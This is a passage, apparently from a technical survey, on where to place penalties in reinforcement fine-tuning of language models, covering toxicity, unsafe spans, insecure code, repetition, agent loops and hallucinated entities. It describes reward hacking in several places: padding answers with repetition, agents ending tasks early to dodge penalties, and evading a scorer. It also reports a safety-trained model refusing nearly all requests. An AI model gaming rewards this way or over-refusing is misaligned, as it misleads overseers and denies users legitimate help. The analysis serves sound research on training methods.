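The experiment has a more serious limit as evidence about reward hacking, because Perspective supplied both the training reward and the final toxicity score. A policy that had learned to write insults that Perspective misses would have scored just as well as one that had learned to avoid insults.

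### Three kinds of error in one answer

The same study has a second experiment, in which the policy answers ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Here Wu and colleagues paid people to mark errors in the answers of a small model, T5-large, and trained three detectors on the marks. Each detector works on a different unit of text:

| Error | Unit | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
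| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The researchers chose the units partly because two people annotating the same answer often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but mostly agreed on whether a given sentence contained one. A penalty on the exact words that one annotator marked would have applied to many words that the other had not marked.

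The first two detectors score each unit at its end, giving +1 if it is clean and −1 if it is faulty. The third gives a score at the end of the answer. The comparison policy learned from an ordinary preference-based reward model.

According to the fact detector, 74.9% of sentences were free of factual errors before reinforcement fine-tuning, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after training with the three detectors. Preference training lowered the share of units without relevance errors from 51.3% to 48.2%, while training with the three detectors left it at 51.3%. The detector-trained policy has an advantage on these measures because it trained against the same detectors, but people who checked 200 answers found the same ordering. They judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. For overall quality, they preferred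 the detector-trained policy in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%. That is 61 answers against 49, a difference that chance could easily produce.

This experiment is weak evidence about the effect of placement, because the detectors changed as well. The preference model's accuracy at identifying the better of two answers was only 57.2%, barely above chance, while the completeness detector's accuracy on its own narrower question was 70.9%. A fair test of placement would have given the sum of the three detectors' scores at the end of the answer, but the study has no such condition.

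When several detectors rewarded different things, the relevance score rose early in training while completeness fell, and later both trends reversed. Increasing the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 110 to 75 tokens and lowered the share of sentences without factual errors from 86.0% to 76.0%. The relevance detector discouraged background information, much of which the policy copied accurately from the passages.

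Removing a detector entirely had larger effects. Without the relevance detector, answers on the development set grew from 102 to 179 tokens, and the policy copied long stretches of the passages. The remaining rewards would favour this copying, since every sentence copied from a reliable passage earns another +1 from the fact detector. Without the fact detector, the policy gave short, direct answers and invented more. Each detector therefore limited a way of gaming the other two, even though each assessed a well-defined type of error.

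### Finding where a response becomes unsafe

Toxicity classifiers can score any piece of text, but a response that gives harmful instructions often begins innocently. To penalize the harmful part, a developer must first find where it starts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a detector that the Qwen team at Alibaba built to find this point. It monitors a chatbot's answer token by token so that an application can interrupt the answer. The team did not use the detector as a training penalty.

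The difficulty was getting training labels for individual tokens. The team already had responses labelled as a whole, so it located the first unsafe token in each unsafe response with two tests:

1. Cut the response off after a given token and have several language models continue it. A second version of Qwen3Guard, which reads complete responses, then rates each result. The cut-off text fails if at least 85% of the continuations turn out unsafe or controversial.
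2. Give the same cut-off text to a large judge model, with an instruction to assess only what is there and not to guess what comes next.

The second test is necessary because a continuation can be harmful even when the text before it is not. If a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and the response begins "Sure, here are the steps", most continuations will be harmful, yet the opening itself contains no instructions. The first token at which both tests fail becomes the boundary, and every token from there on receives the label of the whole response.

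Labelling everything after the boundary as unsafe makes sense for interrupting a chatbot, because an answer that has already given dangerous instructions should stay flagged. If the same labels were used as a training penalty, the policy would learn to stop abruptly once it had started to do harm, because retracting the harm would not lower the penalty. Suppose each flagged token adds 0.01 to the penalty, and a 300-token response becomes unsafe at token 100. If the harmful instructions run to the end, the penalty is 2.01. If they stop after 40 tokens and the rest of the response warns the user and suggests a safe alternative, the penalty is still 2.01. If the response ends after those 40 tokens, the penalty is only 0.40.

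Penalizing the policy once, at the boundary, removes the extra penalty for a warning. This resembles the sentence reward for toxicity, which depends on the change in the score and not on its level. But after a single penalty, the policy receives no further penalty for continuing with the harmful instructions. To discourage that, the developer needs a detector that identifies which later passages add further harm, and these labels don't contain that information.

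The detector also locates unsafe content only approximately. The Qwen team reports that annotators often disagreed about individual tokens, so for testing it asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence and discarded responses on which they disagreed. On the 813 ordinary responses that remained, the first flagged token fell in the marked sentence about 86% of the time. On responses that included the model's written reasoning, which is longer and messier, the detector flagged the harm within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time. A penalty on the flagged token would therefore often miss the passage that caused the flag.

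The team did use the other version of Qwen3Guard as a reward, and the result shows how a whole-response penalty can lead a model to stop answering. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts, giving a reward of 1 if the detector rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. An independent classifier then rated all of the model's responses safe, but the model's refusal rate had risen from 6–13% to 95–97% of requests. Refusal was one of the best policies available because the reward gave no credit for being helpful. In the rice example, by contrast, a better policy existed, but training could get stuck on refusal before reaching it.

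The team then used a helpfulness score as the reward, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. The refusal rate fell to between 5 and 6%, and the same classifier still rated 97 to 98% of responses safe. A second judge, a larger language model, rated only 83 to 87% of them safe. Both rewards apply to the whole response, so these results are evidence about what the reward measures and how large the deductions are, not about span-level penalties. They do show that a policy can learn to avoid unsafe content while rarely refusing, without any local penalty.

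### Insecure code

Some security flaws are easy to locate in the code, such as a call to a function that copies text without checking its length. Others are caused by a missing line. For example, a program might read the tenth element of a list without checking that the list has ten elements. A detector can't flag a wrong token there, because the only flaw is the missing check.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, give this as their reason for treating good and bad code differently. Vulnerabilities, they argue, rarely come from a single token and usually from missing logic, insufficient checks or misused resources. A check that is present, on the other hand, has tokens that training can reward. Their method, SRCode, has a large teacher model read each finished program, mark the tokens that make it secure and look for vulnerabilities.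 Token $t_j$ in a program of $L$ tokens then receives

$$r_j=r_j^{\mathrm{orig}}+\alpha\,[t_j\in T]-\frac{p}{L}\,[\text{program is vulnerable}]$$

$r_j^{\mathrm{orig}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model, $T$ is the set of secure tokens, and $p$ is a penalty that depends on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The security reward applies only to tokens in $T$, while the penalty applies to the whole program.

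SRCode trains a model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches it to find and repair vulnerabilities by imitating examples, and PPO then trains it with the reward above. Quan and colleagues tested the parts of this method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. In the table, CWEval gives the percentage of C and C++ programs that both work and are secure. The other two tests give the percentage of programs that pass a vulnerability check.

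| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

PPO with token rewards improved the fine-tuned model on all three tests, while ordinary PPO made it slightly worse on all three. On CWEval, the model trained with token rewards scored 7.7 points higher than the one trained with ordinary PPO. Scores on two ordinary programming tests rose or stayed level, so the gain did not come from sacrificing general ability.

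But the gain may come from the teacher's extra information rather than from where its rewards and penalties were placed. Ordinary PPO appears to have used only the reward model, without the teacher's penalty for vulnerable programs or its reward for secure tokens. The teacher has 480 billion parameters, and its security judgments are useful wherever in the program they are applied. To isolate the effect of placement, Quan and colleagues would have needed a run that added up the teacher's rewards and penalties and applied the total at the end of the program.

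Spreading the penalty evenly over a program also penalizes early tokens more than late ones, because PPO credits each token with the rewards that arrive at or after it. In a 200-token program with no discount, the first token is credited with the full penalty, but a token three-quarters of the way through is credited with only a quarter of it. A vulnerable line near the end therefore receives only a small part of the penalty. Putting the full penalty on the last token would avoid this bias.

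The second concerns the size of the penalty. The researchers set both $\alpha$ and the penalty's upper limit to 0.2. If that limit applies to the program's total, as the formula suggests, the reward for one secure token equals the largest possible penalty. A program with ten secure tokens and a vulnerability that receives the maximum penalty would still gain a net 1.8. SRCode's results would then be stronger evidence about rewarding good code locally than about penalizing bad code.

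In the paper's own example, the fault can be traced to a single line. The task was to read a list position from a piece of text and return −1 if the position was invalid. The model trained with ordinary PPO checked the position correctly, but if it was invalid, the model's code printed an error and shut down the whole program, which the task forbade. The SRCode model returned −1. A detector could have flagged the line that triggered the shutdown, so a local penalty might have worked here too.

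### Restricting the penalty to certain words

All the methods so far choose positions in a response, whereas *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) chooses entries in the vocabulary. It uses distillation instead of a reward. A student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The method is still relevant to local penalties because it tests a similar idea, that safety training does less damage if it leaves most of the model's behaviour alone.

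The teacher is the same model with a direction added to its internal activations at one layer. Li and colleagues use the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, which makes the model refuse every request, even harmless ones. They then run the altered model on 160 harmless requests and compare its token probabilities at each step of its refusals with those of the original. The tokens whose probability rises most get a vote at that step, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall become the safety tokens. Counting votes prevents a few extreme differences from deciding the list.

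During training, the student answers 100 harmful prompts, and at every position it pays

$$\sum_{v\in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary distillation of this kind sums over the whole vocabulary.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 4.59% to 1.48% across seven tests, while the average score on five tests of general ability rose from 68.90 to 69.17. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, and another method did better. The competing methods used different training data and objectives, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the 50-token restriction.

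The restriction also changes what the student learns, because matching the teacher exactly minimises the full sum but not the restricted one. If the teacher gives one safety token a probability of 0.9 and the other 49 almost none, the restricted sum is smallest when the student gives that token about 0.33 and puts the rest of the probability outside the list. The student moves towards refusing but has no incentive to match the teacher fully. The list comes from refusals of harmless requests, so it contains words used to decline rather than harmful words. Li and colleagues' method can therefore teach a model when to refuse, but it gives no direct signal about which sentence of a partly harmful answer to change.

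### Harm that no single span carries

A program might have one function that reads a file name from the user and another that opens whatever file it is given. Each would be safe if the other behaved differently, but together they let a stranger read any file on the machine. A detector that has to flag one span could reasonably choose either function or the line that connects them.

A span-only penalty on the second function would teach the policy to avoid opening files, even in programs where the names are fixed and safe. Placing the penalty at the end of the span, where the combination is complete, makes it count against both functions. Over many samples, the policy can learn that only the combination is penalized, provided it writes each function in both safe and unsafe combinations often enough for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

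*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) gives the example "Do not transfer to accounts that are not verified." Deleting either "not" makes the instruction wrong or dangerous, but deleting both makes it harmless again, so the sentence's safety depends on the two words together.

Their method of assigning credit accounts for such pairs. After the model writes an answer, the software selects the tokens that received the most attention inside the model, deletes them one or two at a time, and measures how far the answer's reward drops. A token's credit is the average drop over all deletions that include it. Suppose the instruction earns 1 when it is safe and 0 when it is not. Deleting only the first "not" lowers the reward by 1, and deleting both leaves it unchanged, so the first "not" gets a credit of 0.5 over those two deletions. That is more informative than treating it as indispensable,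 though the average doesn't show that its value depends entirely on the other "not". The computation also grows quickly, since ten selected tokens require scoring 55 shortened versions of every answer.

In conversations about medical questions, Belaire and colleagues compared this credit with two simpler schemes, one that treats all tokens alike and one that gives more to later tokens. Theirs did better both at resisting harmful requests and at helping with benign ones. All three schemes start from the same reward for the answer, so the comparison is mainly about how to divide it. The credit is used to train a separate critic, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The critic scores five candidate answers so that the software can favour the better ones. Better credit evidently made a better critic, but Belaire and colleagues did not test whether it would also make a better policy.

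An attacker can also spread the harm over several replies. In the same work, simulated attackers open with innocent health questions and work up to their real request, so each reply may look acceptable on its own. A detector that scores one reply at a time would penalize only the last, even if an earlier one supplied most of what the attacker needed. Belaire and colleagues therefore train their critics to predict the rewards of later turns too, and to account for the user's probable intent. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the answers, the share of medical attacks that failed rose from 45.9% to 75.5%, while the share of benign requests completed fell from 99.0% to 96.2%. The defence combines guesses about intent, predictions over several turns and token credit, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

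## Penalties for repetition

Repetition suits local penalties well. A simple program can find it exactly, and since only the second copy of a sentence is the error, a local penalty can target that copy without penalizing the first.

### The n-gram rule

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give a simple rule for penalizing repeated ones:

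1. Start at the first token of the response and take the run of $N$ tokens that begins there.
2. If the same run has already appeared in the response, give each of its tokens a reward of $P$, a negative number.
3. Add the run to the list of runs seen so far, move one token to the right and repeat.

If $N=3$, $P=-0.05$ and each word is a token, the rule penalizes words 8 to 11 of "Put the rice in the fridge and put the rice in a box" by 0.20 in total. These words are the second "put the rice in", where the run "put the rice" repeats starting at word 8 and "the rice in" repeats starting at word 9. The words "the" and "rice" belong to both runs, but the rule penalizes each word only once because it sets a token's reward instead of adding to it.

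Yeo and colleagues trained with $N=40$, which penalizes long loops but not ordinary phrases. Suppose the policy keeps repeating a 10-token phrase. Four copies incur no penalty. The fifth completes a repeated run of 40 tokens, so the rule penalizes the second to fifth copies by 2.0 in total. Each further repeated token adds another 0.05 to the penalty.

That sudden 2.0 penalty is slightly misplaced. With no discount, the last token of the fifth copy gets a credit of only −0.05, even though it completes the match and a different token there would have avoided the whole penalty. Placing the 2.0 on that last token would fix this. The error matters little in a loop of hundreds of tokens, because most of the penalty comes from tokens that each add their own 0.05.

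### Unlikelihood training

The idea of penalizing individual repeated tokens goes back at least to unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2020). Ordinary language-model training raises the probability of the token that comes next in a human text. Unlikelihood training adds a loss for each unwanted token $c$:

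$$-\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The loss is close to zero when the token is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The unwanted tokens can be words that have already appeared in the text. In another version, the model writes its own continuation, and the unwanted tokens are those inside a repeated n-gram. This method uses no reward, but it places its penalty on the same words as the n-gram rule.

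The unlikelihood loss and a reinforcement penalty differ most when a repeat is almost certain. One step of size 1 on the unlikelihood loss lowers the token's logit by $p$, while a reinforcement penalty of 1 lowers it by $1-p$ when the policy samples the token. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.95, the changes are 0.95 and 0.05. A model stuck in a loop often gives the next repeated token a probability near 1, so the reinforcement penalty has little effect there. It has more effect on earlier tokens, where the model could still have written something else, which is a reason to apply the penalty to some of the text before the repeat.

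### Repetition as a way to earn a length reward

Models sometimes repeat themselves because the reward favors length. Yeo and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems after it had learned to imitate a stronger model's long worked solutions. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew until many ran past the maximum length, and accuracy fell. They therefore made the reward depend on length, giving correct answers from 2 for the shortest down to 1 for the longest. Wrong answers received −10 if they were very short, rising to nearly 0 as they approached the limit of 14,336 tokens. Any answer that hit the limit received −10.

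The researchers wanted the model to think for longer about problems it was getting wrong. But the reward for a wrong answer rises just as much when the extra tokens are padding. By their formula, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets about −9.9, and the same answer padded to 13,000 tokens gets about −0.2. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its solutions to hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which the researchers took as a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

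Yeo and colleagues then added the n-gram rule with a penalty of 0.05 per repeated token. Without a discount, 200 repeated tokens cancel the 10 points that a response can gain from padding. The model's solutions became shorter and its test results improved. This shows that the penalty helped, but because the detector and the penalty were both new, it doesn't show how much the placement of the penalty mattered. The researchers say that penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than a single deduction for the whole response, but they publish no figures for this comparison, which would test placement directly.

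They also found that the penalty had to be larger when the model got few problems right, because the length reward then pushed harder towards long answers and the model repeated itself more.

### How far back the penalty should reach

Yeo and colleagues changed PPO's advantage formula to allow separate discounts for the correctness reward and the repetition penalty. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for three discounts on the penalty, with no discount on the correctness reward.

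| Discount on the penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty falls to half its weight about 70 tokens before the repeat. With 0.999, it does so about 690 tokens before. Yeo and colleagues expected a strongly local penalty to work best, and they used 0.99 in most of their other experiments. However, 0.999 beat 0.99 on all four tests, though by only 0.2 points on MATH-500. The average score with 0.99 was also slightly lower than with no discount. This may be because a penalty that fades within about 70 tokens acts mostly on text already inside the loop, where the model is nearly certain of its next word.

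The discount also changes the size of the penalty. If a loop never ended, a discount of 0.99 would limit the total penalty credited to any one token to 5, and a discount of 0.999 would limit it to 50. Without a discount, the total keeps growing until the response stops. The experiment therefore changes the penalty's reach and size together. It also measures accuracy instead of how often the model repeats itself.

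Discounting the correctness reward did much more harm. With both discounts at 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model had scored before reinforcement. The model quickly dropped any approach that did not lead to an answer at once, presumably because the early steps of a solution received almost no credit. A developer who wants a short-range penalty should therefore discount only the penalty.

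### One deduction for the whole answer

In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) tried a repetition penalty on the whole response and got a much worse result. Their method trains models to solve mathematics problems briefly by recording the length of the shortest correct answer so far to each problem and rewarding shorter correct answers. In one experiment, they also reduced the overall reward by the share of tokens inside repeated 3-grams. If only the second copy counts, 4 of the 13 words in the rice sentence above are repeated, so it would lose 0.31.

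With the repetition penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer was 39% shorter on GSM8K, 7% shorter on MATH500 and 14% shorter on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 73.6% on GSM8K, from 81.1% to 73.1% on MATH500 and from 26.6% to 17.7% on AIME 2024.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight. Their reward formula supports this. Before they added the penalty, a correct answer always earned at least 0.3 and a wrong one never more than 0. With the penalty, a long correct answer that would have earned 0.3 drops to −0.2 if half of its tokens are in repeated 3-grams. A short wrong answer that would have earned 0 drops only to −0.1 if its repeated share is 0.1, so it now scores higher than the correct one. The researchers used GRPO with only two responses per problem, which makes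 the normalised advantages +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, however small the gap. If these two answers were sampled together, training would push fully towards the wrong one.

The detector was also poorly suited to mathematics. Solutions have to repeat phrases such as "x = 2" or "the value of", and a 3-gram rule counts every recurrence as a fault. The length reward already discouraged padding by favouring short answers. HAPO and the experiments of Yeo and colleagues therefore differ in detector, size, training algorithm and length reward as well as in placement. HAPO's losses are evidence against a strong 3-gram penalty, but they don't show that a whole-response penalty with a better detector would fail.

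A threshold can also spare ordinary repetition. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes a response only when the share of its n-grams that are repeats exceeds a set level, and the penalty then grows in proportion. In the rice sentence, 2 of the 11 three-word runs (18%) are repeats, so a 20% threshold would let it pass. Repetition penalties remain a common safeguard in recent work. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) included one to stop models from gaming the reward through length while being trained to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish.

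### Agents that repeat their own actions

The closest comparison of where to place a penalty for repetition involves agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the results. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with the same arguments and exactly the same result. In one of their examples, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searched for an unvisited server and got row 3, column 0. It never marked that server as visited, so two further searches returned the same position.

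The main experiments use Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent solves through many tool calls. Whenever the history exceeds 4,096 tokens, the model summarises the older part and continues from the summary. Summarising makes loops more common. The untrained agent looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries.

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train one version of this agent with a penalty for every looping action and another with a single reward for the whole episode, meaning the agent's complete attempt at a task. The table also includes their own method, which learns from pairs of actions. The results come from 300 tasks held out of training.

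| Training | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| GRPO, one reward per episode | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| GRPO, penalty per looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Preference pairs (DeLoop) | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The gap between 47.3% and 15.0% is much larger than the gains from local credit in mathematics described earlier. This is consistent with placement mattering most in long attempts, where a single reward at the end has to cover about 15 actions and GRPO has no value model to divide it among them.

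But the two rewards may differ in size and in how they count faults. Chen and colleagues don't give the formula or size of either one. Before training, a run that loops contains 6.5 looping actions on average, so if the episode reward is a yes-or-no deduction equal to the penalty for one action, the local version deducts 6.5 times as much on average. A yes-or-no reward would also give no signal in any GRPO group where every run looped. Both effects could widen the gap even if the placement of the penalty made no difference. Applying the sum of the local penalties at the end of the episode would test placement alone. Each GRPO result also comes from a single training run.

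The penalty reduced repetition without teaching the agent what to do instead. Chen and colleagues took 250 moments at which an agent had looped and recorded what each trained agent did next. The penalty lowered the share of repeated calls from 15.6% to 5.6%. The agent chose the action that had eventually broken the original loop slightly less often than before (18.8% of the time, down from 20.8%). The share of cases in which it declared the task finished rose from 3.6% to 26.0%. Neither GRPO reward in the table gave credit for solving the task, so finishing early was an easy way to avoid the penalty. The share of tasks solved barely changed, which suggests that many of the steps the agent no longer took had been useless.

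### Learning from the agent's own recovery

The preference-pair method tries to supply the missing replacement. When an agent loops and later does something else, the software pairs the looping action $y^-$ with the first later action $y^+$ that breaks the loop. In the server example, $y^-$ is the repeated search and $y^+$ is the call that marks the server as visited. The software attaches both to the history $x$ just before the repeat, and training minimises

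$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the untrained model, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The loss falls when the model favours the recovery over the repeat more strongly than it did before training. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from stored pairs and needs no reward. The pairs also need no information about whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of them came from failed attempts.

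With 8,000 pairs, the share of tasks with a loop fell to 6.1%. Both halves of the pair contributed. Imitating only the recoveries left 37.7% of tasks with loops, and replacing each recovery with a random action from the same history left 41.9%. But most of the change came from making the looping action less likely. Its average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6 in the training logs, while that of the recovery fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. The share of tasks solved also rose on larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% with 14 billion parameters and from 37.7% to 44.8% with 32 billion.

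The difference between 6.1% and the GRPO penalty's 15.0% is weak evidence that recoveries help, because the two methods also use different losses and data. Both methods act on individual actions, so the difference isn't evidence about placement.

Chen and colleagues also tested a blocker, a program that refuses any repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. It reduced executed loops to 5.7% of tasks, but the agent still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). The agent had to write out each call before the program could refuse it, so the blocker saved no tokens. After DeLoop training, the agent proposed repeated calls in only 13.6% of tasks. With both the training and the blocker, it executed a loop in 1.3% of tasks.

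### When repetition is useful

Much repetition in good writing is deliberate. A proof restates an equation before using it, and a programmer may show a draft of a function and then the full version with one line corrected. Even the 40-token rule would penalize the unchanged lines of the second version if they ran on long enough. Agents also often have to repeat actions, such as running the same tests after changing the code.

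Chen and colleagues allow for this by comparing results as well as calls, so running the tests again counts as a loop only if the output is identical. Training on preference pairs cut looping calls from about 3.7 to about 0.1 per task, but it also cut repeated calls that returned something new from about 1.6 to about 0.3. Shorter attempts explain part of the drop in useful repeats. But the researchers also tested the agent at 80 points where trying again was reasonable because an earlier repeat of the call had returned a new result. The untrained agent tried again 51.7% of the time and the trained one 36.1%.

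With the same number of pairs and the same training settings, a looser detector that counted nearly identical results as the same reduced loops further, from 6.1% to 3.0% of tasks, but also lowered the share of tasks solved from 25.9% to 20.0%. Near-duplicate calls, such as the same search with a slightly different argument, are often part of normal exploration. Among untrained agents with their full history, tasks that contained such calls were less likely to fail than tasks without them.

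Training too strongly did similar harm even with the exact detector. Raising the learning rate to nearly four times its usual value cut loops to 0.7% of tasks, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of them. An agent can avoid repetition by doing almost nothing, so developers tuning a repetition penalty need to track how many tasks the agent solves as well as how often it loops.

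## Penalties for overconfident and unsupported claims

Overconfidence is harder to detect than repetition, and the word covers three different faults:

- A false claim, such as "cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge". The policy needs to change the number.
- A true claim in wording that is too strong, such as "rice that you chill within an hour is certain to be safe tomorrow". The rice will probably be fine, so the policy needs to change only "certain".
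- Praise or emphasis beyond the evidence, such as calling a box with a lid "a brilliant way to store rice". The policy should drop the adjective.

The false promise in the rice answer, "guaranteed to stay safe for two weeks", has both of the first two faults. If a penalty teaches the policy to write "should stay safe for two weeks" instead, the claim sounds less certain, but the user may still eat unsafe rice.

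### Why confident guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes overconfident claims partly to scoring that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday and the policy's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Even a random date has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

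Under GRPO, this scoring directly discourages honest "I don't know" answers. Suppose a group of four contains two such answers, one wrong guess and one correct guess, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73, and the two "I don't know" answers get −0.58, the same as the wrong guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence that the developer wants the model to have before it answers. If the policy's answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

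$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p>t$. For $t=0.75$ the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A policy that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should say that it doesn't know. One that is 90% sure expects 0.6 and should answer.

The same reasoning applies to single claims in a long answer. If a true detail adds 0.2 to the overall reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, including the detail raises the expected reward when the policy assigns it more than a 75% probability of being true. If the scorer rewards specific details and never detects false ones, including any detail raises the expected reward. The threshold depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain, regardless of where in the response the developer applies the penalty.

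Kalai and colleagues wrote about benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, and ran no training experiment. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. Programs that check final answers during reinforcement fine-tuning often score them the same way.

They also explain why the policy can't correct some false claims. A model can't infer a birthday from other facts. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining if 20% of the birthdays in its pretraining text appear there only once. Because a penalty doesn't supply the missing date, it can only teach the policy to leave the date out, hedge it or admit ignorance.

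### Sentence checks and claim comparisons

The simplest detector compares each sentence with a source, as Wu and colleagues' fact detector did with Wikipedia passages. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* uses a classifier called HHEM-2.1 for this. When people marked the unsupported sentences in 200 responses, the classifier found 83% of them, and 86% of its flags were correct. Because such a detector checks only whether the source supports a sentence, it passes a false sentence if the source contains the same mistake and flags a true one if the source doesn't mention it.

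*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, takes a finer approach by comparing individual claims. A large judge model receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption. It lists the differences between the captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs, and checks each one against the image, so an error in the reference caption need not mislead it. Three experts reviewed about 300 labels that the same judge model had produced in a similar evaluation and agreed with 87% of them.

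The reference caption mainly helps the judge decide what to look for. On the same captions, the judge found 1.52 false claims and 0.80 missing facts per caption with a reference, and 0.97 and 0.44 without one.

Claim comparison can identify a false claim but not the tokens that a local penalty should target. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that rewriting a response as a list of claims breaks the link between each claim and the words that expressed it. ClaimDiff-RL doesn't need token positions because it combines all the errors into one score for the caption.

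### Probes and the "born in 2002" problem

Obeso and colleagues record where unsupported claims occur by labelling entities (names, dates, places and citations), which have clear boundaries in the text. A large model with web search marks each entity in a long answer as supported or not. They then train a probe to estimate, for every token, the probability that it belongs to a made-up entity. The simplest probe takes only a weighted sum of the answering model's activations at one late layer, so it adds almost no computation to generating the answer.

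AUC measures the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen false entity a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version trained together with small additions to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which takes more compute, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It reached 0.71.

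The labels behind these probes are imperfect. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling model found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. When the model labelled an entity as having too little information, the researchers counted it as false. A penalty based on these labels would therefore discourage some details that are true but obscure. It would also mostly miss overly strong wording, since words such as "guaranteed" are not entities.

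Even a correct label usually covers more than the error. If a person was born in 2001 and the answer says "born in 2002", the label covers the whole phrase, although only the last token, "02", is wrong. A probe that learns to flag every token in the phrase will also learn to distrust "born in", which is harmless. Obeso and colleagues deal with this by combining two losses:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i\in T} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)\;+\;\omega\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

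Here $p_i$ is the probe's probability for token $i$, and $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of token $i$ and span $s$, where 1 means false. $T$ is the set of all tokens and $S$ is the set of labelled spans. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside labelled spans and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside them.

Suppose the date in "born in 2002" is wrong, and the probe gives 0.1 to "born", "in" and "20", and 0.9 to "02". Before weighting, the first sum adds a penalty of about 7.0 for this phrase, nearly all of it from the three harmless tokens. The second sum uses only the highest probability in the span and adds 0.11. If the date is correct, the second sum still requires a low probability on every token, because any high one would become the maximum. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe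 first gets a signal from every token and later learns to concentrate on the wrong one.

A span-level penalty has the same problem as the probe. If it applies to every token in "born in 2002", it makes the policy less likely to mention births. Penalizing only the tokens where the probe's score peaks would be more precise.

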